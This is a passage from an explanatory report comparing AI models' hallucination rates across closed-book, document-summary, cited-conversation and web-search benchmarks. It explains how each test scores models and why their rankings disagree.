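| Claude Fable 5 (max) | September 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 43 |
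| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 |

Google's models became more accurate before they became less likely to make up answers. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead when it came out in November 2025 and answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its hallucination rate was the same, at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and its net score on the board kept by Jackson and colleagues was 33, compared with 16 for Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures are consistent with both models answering about 55% of questions correctly, and with wrong answers falling from roughly 39 to 22 per 100 questions.

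Gemini 4's 4% was measured on the new questions, so it can't be compared exactly with results from the old ones. But the change of questions is unlikely to explain most of the difference, and something in the models has changed as well. The hallucination rate excludes questions a model gets right, so removing easy ones affects it much less than it affects accuracy.

OpenAI followed a similar course, but later. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4, a gain that Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed largely to greater knowledge, with only a modest drop in guessing. At the highest setting then available, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy of any model tested up to April 2026. But on the spring leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, its net score was 20, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33.

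The large change came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September. At max effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). For any plausible starting accuracy, this means about half as many wrong answers. Extra knowledge can explain only about four fewer errors per 100 questions, and the rest of the drop comes from Astra declining to answer. At high effort, Astra led the leaderboard Artificial Analysis published that month with 44 points, one more than Fable 5.1.

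Anthropic's models went in the other direction. At its launch, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points more than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate went up by 14 percentage points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A net score can rise alongside the rate only if accuracy rises a good deal. Here it must have gone up by 9 or 10 points, with two or three more wrong answers per 100 questions. (The scores on the summer board from Artificial Analysis, 61% accuracy and a net score of 37, imply a rate nearer 62%. The new graders or a different effort setting may account for the gap.)

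Fable 5.1 repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it got 67.2% of the questions right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, and that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model attempted more questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change.

xAI's Grok also changed sharply. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in November 2025. By the following spring, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the Jackson and colleagues board, at 17%.

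Many users' views of these companies still date from the launch results, in which Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed nearly every time they did not know the answer. By September 2026, Astra was declining to answer more readily than Fable 5.1, with a hallucination rate of 51% compared with 72.6%.

### Size, knowledge and willingness to decline

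Among open-weight models, whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found a clear tendency for accuracy to rise with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They found no clear link between size and hallucination rate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, already old in 2025, had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 did better than other models of its size and some larger ones.

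General ability is also a poor guide to whether a model will make up answers. In 2025, MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b both did well on the wider Intelligence Index, which then consisted mostly of reasoning, coding and science tests, but badly on this one. A model can work through a hard maths problem and still invent the name of a court case, because it can check a proof by reasoning but can't check a half-remembered name that way.

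The lowest hallucination rates often belong to tiny models. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis listed LFM3-1.7B third, at 8%, just behind the two Geminis. On version 1, MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%. Going by their names, these models have one or two billion parameters, which is far too few to hold thousands of expert-level facts. They can only reach such rates by declining to answer almost every question. A hypothetical model that got 5 questions in 100 right, got 5 wrong and declined 90 would have a hallucination rate of about 5%, close to Gemini 4's, and a net score of zero. Anyone choosing a model by its hallucination rate should therefore also check its accuracy.

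A knowledgeable model could also have a low rate either because it has become better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, or because it has become more reluctant to answer anything. Accuracy helps to separate these causes, because general reluctance lowers it, as the consistency check did for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but its accuracy was almost the same. Nearly all the extra questions it declined must have been ones it would have got wrong, unless new knowledge made up for the right answers it lost. Astra's accuracy rose, and better self-knowledge is the more likely explanation in both cases.

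### What the developers have explained, and what is conjecture

If OpenAI's researchers are right that tests and training reward guessing, a developer who changes the rewards should get a model that declines to answer more often. The drop in made-up answers from Sol to Astra is consistent with this, as is the drop from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. But the scores measure only behavior, so it is conjecture that changed rewards caused either drop. A public test that penalizes guessing may also have given developers a reason to work on the problem. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

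Size is the usual explanation for differences in accuracy, but there is little evidence for it in closed models. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues suggested that its scale might be the reason. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, had just said that it has 3 trillion parameters, but the testers could say only that it may be larger than its rivals.

Part of the rise in Anthropic's rates can be explained without more guessing, because a model's rate also rises when it learns the answers to questions it used to decline. This effect is small for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 had learned 1.8 more answers per 100 questions and made no new errors, its rate would have risen from 63.6% to about 67%. Fable 5.1's measured rate was 72.6%, so it also guesses more than Fable 5.

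### Differences by domain

No model led in every field at launch. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who need specialist knowledge should choose a model by its score in their own field.

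This advice is sensible if the differences are real, but some of them are probably noise. The three leaders' overall scores were within five points of each other. If the domains were equal in size, each had 1,000 questions, and a model like Opus 4.1 would have a margin of error of about five points either way in each domain, just from the choice of questions. The ten repeated runs don't remove this uncertainty, because they all used the same questions. A different set could easily reverse a narrow lead in one domain. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests, because both answer the same questions, but how much more depends on how often they get the same questions wrong.

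Version 1.1 has about 500 questions per domain, which gives a model like Fable 5.2 a margin of error of about six points. Each of the 42 topics has only 71 questions on average, and the margin rises to about 16 points, so only very large differences are meaningful for a single topic. There are even fewer public questions, and Jackson and colleagues advised against using their first public set for results by domain.

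Artificial Analysis shows the current domain scores in a grid that colors each field separately, from green for the best model to red for the worst. A model that is green in law and yellow in health did better relative to other models in law than in health, but it may still make more errors in law.

The domains also test somewhat different kinds of memory. The questions generally avoid details that depend on one particular text, except in law, because lawyers need to know what a given section of a statute contains. A model that invents section numbers will therefore do badly in law, even if it understands the legal principles.

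### Do models miss the same questions?

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions on version 1. These could be the same 24 questions or two entirely different sets, which matters to anyone who checks one model's answer by asking another. If the sets didn't overlap, Opus would either answer correctly or refuse whenever Fable was wrong, and either response would warn the user. If they overlapped completely, Opus would never supply the right answer when Fable was wrong.

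Total scores can't show where in this range a pair of models falls, but there are reasons to expect a good deal of overlap. A fact that appears only once on the public web is likely to be rare in the training data of every company that trains on it. Filtering also increases the overlap, because Jackson and colleagues used many models' failures to decide which questions were hard enough to keep. The differences between domains suggest less overlap, at least for models from different companies. If Opus 4.1 really was stronger in law and Grok 4 in health, some of their errors must have been on different questions.

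When models invent answers to the same question, the answers often differ, because nothing in the question points to one particular falsehood. For example, three models each invented a different title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, so a user who had asked any two of them would have seen that at least one was wrong. Widespread mistakes are more dangerous. If many web pages give the same wrong date, several models may repeat it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

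Anyone with access to two models can measure this on the public questions. If each gets 24 in 100 wrong and the errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 6. A higher number shows that their errors overlap, but this may be because some questions are harder for every model, not because the two share a flaw. Counting how often they give the same wrong answer to the questions both missed is more informative. Two models will rarely give the same wrong name, date or exact figure by chance, so frequent matches would suggest a common source.

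## Do the differences hold when a model works from documents or in a long conversation?

The differences mostly don't hold when a model works from documents or in a long conversation. A model that rarely guesses at an obscure date may still add details to a report it is summarizing, and one that often guesses from memory may be very good at noticing that a document doesn't contain the answer. The tests also differ, since AA-Omniscience grades one short answer at a time, while tests with documents usually grade a whole summary or each claim in a long reply.

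### Summaries and the automatic checker

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, keeps a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing. Each model receives an article and a prompt to summarize it "using only the information in the given passage", in at most a fifth of the original length. Vectara's checker, a specialized model called HHEM, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, and each of these counts once, however many errors it contains.

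The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes what seems to be an early version of the checker. The checker's developers started with a small language model from Microsoft, trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then trained it further on summaries. It takes the source and summary together and outputs a probability that they are consistent. It doesn't look anything up, so it can't determine whether an unsupported statement is true.

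Vectara has published part of one article from its collection, in which the writer describes a first panic attack at 19, in a dorm room. The article says that two to three percent of Americans have panic disorder and 18.1% have some kind of anxiety disorder. A summary stating that 18.1% of Americans have panic disorder would contradict the article. Naming the writer's medication would add a detail, since the article mentions medication but not which one. Calling the writer "a college student" would be a sensible guess based on the dorm room. All three statements lack support in the text, though few readers would mind the last.

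Closed-book tests are difficult because nobody outside a company knows exactly what its model learned in training. Checking summaries avoids this problem because all the evidence is in the source document. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* calls the hallucination rate in summaries a good analogue for how truthful models are overall, but later results make that hard to believe.

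### The move to harder documents

Until late 2025 the leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and calculated the rates from the 831 that every model summarized. By August 2025 the leading models had similar rates. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 1.4%, or about 12 bad summaries, and GPT-4o had 1.5%. A difference of one summary is too small to show which model is better.

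In November 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are what it calls high-complexity texts, such as a manual on how a chip's pins determine the order in which a device tries to start up. Vectara also added the length limit and the instruction "Do not infer" to the prompt.

The table compares the last scores on the old documents with the first scores on the new ones. Vectara gave some of the new scores only as "above 10%".

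| Model | Old documents, August 2025 | New documents, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 (old score at high effort) | 1.4% | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not yet released | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

GPT-5's score became seven times worse in three months because the test changed. Both the documents and the prompt were different, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The changes affected the large reasoning models far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model whose score hardly changed. It ranked first, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind.

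Vectara found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with article length. It also noted that several of the models above 10% are "thinking" models. This doesn't show that the reasoning itself causes the additions, since those models differ from Flash-Lite in many other ways. One possible explanation is that small models tend to stay close to the source's wording, while more capable ones rephrase, connect distant passages and fill in background from their own knowledge. That is conjecture, but it would also explain why the stronger models make mistakes on long technical manuals, which give them more to connect and explain.

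Vectara calculates a model's hallucination rate using only the articles the model summarized. A model could lower this rate by refusing difficult articles, so the leaderboard also shows an answer rate. Vectara's list of the 25 best models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

### Why Gemini 4 Argon does well on one test and not the other

Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4% on AA-Omniscience, but it adds unsupported detail to about 12% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. This is in the same range as Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. Google seems to have greatly reduced hallucination on AA-Omniscience while making little or no improvement in how often its models add unsupported detail to summaries.

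The percentages have different denominators, which accounts for some of the gap. The 4% covers only the questions that Argon failed to answer correctly, each about one fact, while the 12% is a share of all its summaries, each of which contains many. Suppose a summary makes ten claims, and each has a 1.3% chance of being unsupported. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is

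1 − 0.987^10 ≈ 12%

So Argon may be getting nearly 99 claims in 100 from the text and still fail one summary in eight.

The tasks also reward different behavior. AA-Omniscience invites a model to decline questions, but Vectara's prompt lets it refuse only if the text is unreadable or insufficient, which ordinary articles are not. A model summarizing an article only has to leave things out and doesn't need to assess whether it can answer a question correctly.

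A true fact recalled from memory earns a point in a closed-book test, but should count as an error in a summary of an article that doesn't mention it.

### Does the checker punish reasonable inference?

To some extent it does, and Vectara intends it to. The current prompt forbids inference, so a model that calls the panic-attack writer a college student has broken an instruction, even if the guess is sensible. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that tests of faithfulness to a supplied text are closely tied to the ability to follow instructions and may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to make things up.

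*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of summaries in which people have marked the unsupported parts before it grades a new one. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports higher error rates for twelve models than Vectara's old leaderboard did. GPT-4.1 had 11.9% compared with 2.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 16.1% compared with 4.4%. If most of the flagged errors were harmless inferences, a judge guided by people's decisions should have found fewer errors.

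The two leaderboards use different tasks, so comparing the models' rankings is more informative than comparing their rates. Of these twelve models, o3-mini at high effort had the lowest rate on the old leaderboard, 0.8%, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 had the highest, 7.7%. With FaithJudge, R1 came third and o3-mini sixth. So the objection doesn't give us reason to think that models add less than Vectara reports, but it does point to a real weakness, because a different judge and different tasks can change the ranking. Vectara also hosts FaithJudge, so it isn't an independent check.

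How much the inferences matter depends on the reader. A lawyer summarizing a witness statement needs the summary to say "in a dorm room" without inferring that the person was a student, while someone skimming a magazine article probably prefers "student". For the second reader, Vectara's figure overstates the harm. Finding out by how much requires reading a sample of the failed summaries to see what the models added.

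### HalluHard: conversations with sources

A summary is still a single task with one document. Fan and colleagues wanted something closer to how people use chatbots, with open questions, follow-ups and answers that cite sources. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions in four domains:

- Legal cases (250 questions). Most come from an existing set of verified legal questions, and a law student reviewed another 50 that a model had modeled on past California bar exams. One asks whether a witness may testify that a defendant had talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away on the eve of the crime.
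- Research questions (250), which GPT-5-mini wrote from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half are well known, with more than 1,000.
- Medical guidelines (250), also by GPT-5-mini, from published guidelines such as those of Britain's NICE.
- Coding (200), in Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping computers in a cluster in step.

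After the model answers, a second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, then another after the next answer, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

For the three domains with citations, the grading works claim by claim. A language model first extracts the separate factual claims and their sources from an answer. The graders sample five claims from each answer so that a long answer has no more chances to fail than a short one. For each claim, another model searches the web in up to five rounds, usually opening up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most. A judge then decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test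 counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the second kind of failure with a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation to Wei and colleagues is correct, but they required answers that don't change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper existed would have let the claim through. Older automatic judges often missed such errors because they saw search-engine snippets rather than the full text.

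Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the judge's decisions on ten answers containing more than 120 claims. The judge's decisions matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. The judge's results are good for an automatic judge, but about one in eight of its decisions on support may still be wrong, and the check covered only research questions.

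Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages, imported functions or arguments to real functions that don't exist. An answer fails if it contains even one. For example, a model may call `read_jsonl` from the Python library pandas, which has no such function.

### What HalluHard found, with and without search

The table gives February 2026 hallucination rates at default effort for some of the 17 configurations. The first three columns are shares of claims and the coding column is a share of answers, so the average mixes two units and is useful only for a rough ranking.

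| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
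| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |

The 84% rate measures how often a reader who followed one of Opus's citations would fail to find the claim it was meant to support. It doesn't mean that 84% of what Opus wrote about research was false, because a true claim also fails if it is attached to the wrong paper. Without search, a model has to recall both a fact and a document that states it, which very few people could do from memory.

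Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But it made no real difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Opus did slightly worse on coding with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models because their interfaces had no built-in search. The two best rows in the table therefore belong to the only two companies whose models they tested with search.

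Search reduces wrong citations by a larger proportion than it reduces unsupported claims. On research questions, it lowered the share of claims with a wrong source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell by less than a third for GPT-5.2, from 73.8% to 51.6%, and by about two-thirds for Opus, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Claude's lead here may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read. It cited encyclopedic sources far more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link, so GPT was often citing a paper it had seen only in part. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in how well the models read their sources. A scientist might still prefer the original paper, provided that someone checks it.

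Among models from the same company, larger and newer ones did better. GPT-5 nano, mini and the standard GPT-5 averaged 85.1%, 75.9% and 71.8% (lower is better), and Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus also improved with size. Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.2 but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek, and raising the reasoning effort further didn't reliably help.

### Do errors grow as a conversation goes on?

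The differences hold on the three tasks with citations. Fan and colleagues found that the rates rose from one turn to the next. They suggest that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes because it rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later.

That range is evidence of copying, but at least four in five wrong references did not reappear, so copying may be only one cause. The follow-up questions could be another. People usually follow a general answer with a more specific question, and if the model playing the user does the same, the third question will be harder than the first. An experiment could separate the two causes by replacing the model's first answer with a correct one and asking the same follow-up.

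In coding, the rates fell as conversations typically narrowed from building something to fixing one function or handling one awkward case, which left less room for invented code. So whether the rates rise or fall depends not only on length but also on whether the conversation is moving towards facts the model knows less well, or towards a smaller problem with the relevant code already in the conversation.

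HalluHard's conversations are also short, at three turns. Users who complain that a chatbot "loses the thread" are often describing a problem that appears after dozens of messages, which HalluHard doesn't test.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered because they assume something false. The simplest case is asking who painted a picture that never existed, and a good answer points out that the picture doesn't seem to exist. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions in the arts, geography, history, research and science. For the arts and research, they used the same wording to ask about invented artworks and paper titles as about real but little-known ones, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations.

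The models tended to decline when an item didn't exist and to make something up when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one has left a faint trace, enough to prompt a guess.

This should make us cautious about tests that use only invented names. A model could pass them by recognizing that a name is unfamiliar, and still fail when a question makes a false claim about something familiar. For example, a question asking why Adam Kalai wrote his dissertation at Harvard includes a real person and a real university, and only someone who knows that he was at Carnegie Mellon would notice the error. If the faint-traces explanation is right, such questions should be harder than questions about imaginary paintings.

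*HALC-Bench*, published by the industry analyst Cem Dilmegani in August 2026, tests models with 204 questions about a metric that the target document doesn't contain. The test places long texts at the beginning, middle and end of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The score is the percentage of cases in which the model didn't fabricate evidence for the missing metric.

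| Model | Resisted fabricating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 92.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |

Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but in an "agentic" setup, so its score isn't directly comparable with the rest. With 204 questions, the differences among the first few models could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, roughly 4 failures compared with 38, is too large to be chance.

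GPT-5.5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at noticing that a figure wasn't in the document, but it guessed far more often on the closed-book questions in AA-Omniscience, where Opus 4.8 had a hallucination rate of about 36%. Closed-book questions require a model to judge its own memory, whereas document questions require it to search a long text and trust the result when it finds nothing. A fair document test also needs answerable questions about the same documents, because a model that always replied "the document doesn't say" would get full marks if every question were unanswerable.

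### Can a model have one rate?

HalluHard almost reverses the closed-book ranking from late 2025. The table shows four models with comparable results on AA-Omniscience version 1 from its first months, HalluHard without search, and Vectara's new documents.

| Model | Closed-book hallucination rate | HalluHard average | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 79.5% | no score given |
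| Grok 4 | 64% | not tested | above 10% |
| GPT-5 (high; Thinking on HalluHard) | 81% | 64.8% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 61.9% | 13.6% |

Haiku had the lowest closed-book rate at launch but the third highest rate of the 17 configurations on HalluHard. Its closed-book rate was low because it often declined to answer, but a request for a detailed answer with citations gives it few chances to decline. Fan and colleagues also found that models declined far more often on short questions than in long answers.

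Tests of the same broad kind can disagree too. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a study from the University of Hong Kong's business school, scored 37 models in Chinese on factual errors and, separately, on faithfulness to the context. It gave OpenAI's o3 49 for the first and 100 for the second. But on Vectara's old news stories, o3 had a hallucination rate of 6.8%, worse than the 1.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model. Either result alone would be misleading about how o3 handles documents in general.

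A single hallucination rate for a model is therefore an average over unspecified tasks. Separate rates are more useful, such as the scores Google's FACTS suite gives for memory and documents, because readers can choose the one closest to their own work. A 4% closed-book rate is nearly irrelevant to summarizing contracts. For cited medical answers, the relevant results are those that have search switched on and check whether the sources support the claims. On HalluHard, even the best configuration's sources failed to support 29% of its medical claims.

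## When do models search the web before answering, and how much does it help?

In the tests with documents, models were given a document, but a model with web search has to recognize when it needs one and then find it. Models differ widely in how well they do this. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on facts too recent for them to have learned in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched about nine times in ten, but Mistral Small searched only one time in five. Search usually raises accuracy, especially for models that recall facts poorly. It can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and it makes some models less likely to respond that a question has no answer.

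### Four steps that can fail

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ask in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan status, meant for drugs against rare diseases, to the drug with DrugBank number DB11978. The answer is October. A model has to complete four steps to find it, and each can fail:

- Deciding to search. A model that doesn't know the month and skips the search has to guess, with about a one in twelve chance of being right.
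- Writing the query. The agency's pages may not use DrugBank numbers, so the model may need to look up the drug's name and then search for that. A query that just repeats the question could find nothing.
- Reading the results. A page may give separate dates for the application, the decision and its publication.
- Using the results faithfully. A model can open the right page and still answer from memory, or give the right month with a link to a page that doesn't mention it.

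When a model gives the wrong month, the user can't tell which step failed. To find the cause, a tester needs a log of the queries the model sent and the pages it received.

Searching isn't always the right response to a gap in knowledge. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model can choose between calling a tool, asking the user a follow-up question, and admitting that its tools can't provide the answer. The leading models of the time had a lot of room for improvement on this test.

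### Search off, optional or forced

Developers using an API can leave out the search tool, let the model decide whether to use it, or require the model to use it. Chat products usually let the model decide, although users can ask for a search. "Deep research" modes, which produce long reports, search by default.

When search is optional, a model's instructions affect how often it searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan told their models to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. When they later audited their code, they found GPT-5 mini had never received this instruction, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. A chat product's system prompt can also affect how often a model searches, so the same model may search more or less often in an app than through the API.

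Searches are also easy to miscount. The code in the same study recorded a search whenever Gemini 2.5 Flash returned any response, so all 400 of its runs were counted as searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan therefore excluded Gemini from their comparisons. Counting the queries that the model sent is safer.

### How to score the decision

Whether a model needs to search depends on what it already knows. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each question with search off, forced and optional. Comparing the off and forced runs shows whether a search would help, and the optional run shows whether the model searches when it has the option.

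The table applies this design to an invented model with 100 questions. "Wrong" includes declined questions.

| Search off | Search forced | Questions | Model chose to search | Model didn't search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 13 | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | 100 | 43 | 57 |

The model knew the answers to 60 questions and searched on 15 of them anyway, so its over-searching rate is 15/60, or 25%. It didn't know the answers to the other 40 and didn't search on 12 of them, so its under-searching rate is 12/40, or 30%. Both rates are needed because a model that always searched would have an under-searching rate of zero.

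Accuracy is 60% with search off and 85% with search forced. With search optional it is 80%, assuming that searches the model chooses work as well as forced ones. Perfect decisions about when to search would give 90% with only 30 searches. The model therefore scores 5 points lower than it would by always searching, but makes fewer than half as many searches. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the price of a search and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

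Searching would have led to a correct answer in only 8 of the 12 cases where it was skipped. In the other four, it wouldn't have helped, and the best response was to decline. A fuller table would therefore list wrong and declined answers separately.

Running each question only once can mislead, because a lucky guess makes a search look unnecessary. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools for mathematics, ran each question eight times without tools and counted it as easy for a model only if at least half the answers were correct. The questions that need a search also differ between models. A model that knows more has fewer of them, and they are probably harder to look up.

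Pathirage and Srijomkwan avoided the search-off run by sorting questions by date, assuming that a model can't know about news published after its training ended. This takes fewer runs and gives every model the same questions, but the assumption isn't entirely safe. Their questions were multiple choice, and models without search were right 69% to 79% of the time when they answered one about recent news instead of declining. Some of the questions evidently contained enough clues for a good guess.

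### What comparisons of the decision found

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested the models on 400 questions. Half were about single facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The rest were textbook questions, which all the models answered almost perfectly from memory. Each model used its own company's search tool and could choose "not enough information to answer".

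| Model | Needed searches skipped | Needless searches | Accuracy on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5% | 1% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 1% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Mistral Small's trouble was almost entirely in failing to search. When it did search, it got 38 of 39 questions right. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, which suggests that it often detected that it lacked information but didn't look for it.

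The Claude figures are much less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, declined to answer after 79 of its 124 apparent searches. In 31 of those 79 cases, it gave a reason that mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that their setup, which limited output to 100 tokens, kept the search results from reaching the final answer.

Even the two best models relied partly on the question's wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a hint such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 textbook questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the news questions with a hint but only 77% to 82% of those without. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. Putting a date in a question may therefore make a search more likely, though the study didn't test this.

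Wu and colleagues tested a newer closed model, GPT-5.5, and six open-weight models. In their main web task, the models described 500 people, places and other entities taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model checked their claims. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Search off | Search forced | Search optional (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
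| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |

Forcing GPT-5.5 to search on every question raised its score by only one point, because the answers that got worse nearly cancelled out those that improved. The results for gpt-oss-120b show how this happens, with search improving 44% of the answers that were weak or middling from memory but making 32% of the already good ones worse.

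GPT-5.5 would probably gain less from choosing better when to search than the 9 points shown in the last column. That figure uses the better of two runs for each question, and two runs would differ somewhat even if search made no difference. The search tool returned only titles, short extracts and links, so the test may understate what a model could gain from reading whole pages.

The Mistral models tested in the two studies hardly ever searched, although the versions and search tools differed. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time. Developers can easily correct the first problem by forcing searches and the second by turning search off for simple questions. GPT-5.5 is harder to correct because it made needless searches and skipped useful ones.

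Wu and colleagues also found that models may not use all the information they have about their own knowledge. They trained a small classifier on each open-weight model's internal state, and for most models it predicted whether the model needed help more accurately than the model's own statement did. When the classifier decided whether gpt-oss-120b should search, the share of questions it searched for rose from 30% to 72%, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.76.

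One likely cause of needless tool use is training that rewards a correct final answer but ignores the number of tool calls. Zeng and colleagues found that tool calls rose as such training went on. When they also rewarded efficiency, two models made 61% and 67% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy. On the easy and hard questions they tested, Gemini 3 Pro used tools almost regardless of difficulty, making 0.86 calls per easy question and 0.88 per hard one. Its accuracy on the easy questions was 11 points lower with tools than without. The tasks were school and competition mathematics, so these results may not carry over to web search.

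None of these studies covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models, so they don't show which current product makes the best decisions about searching.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

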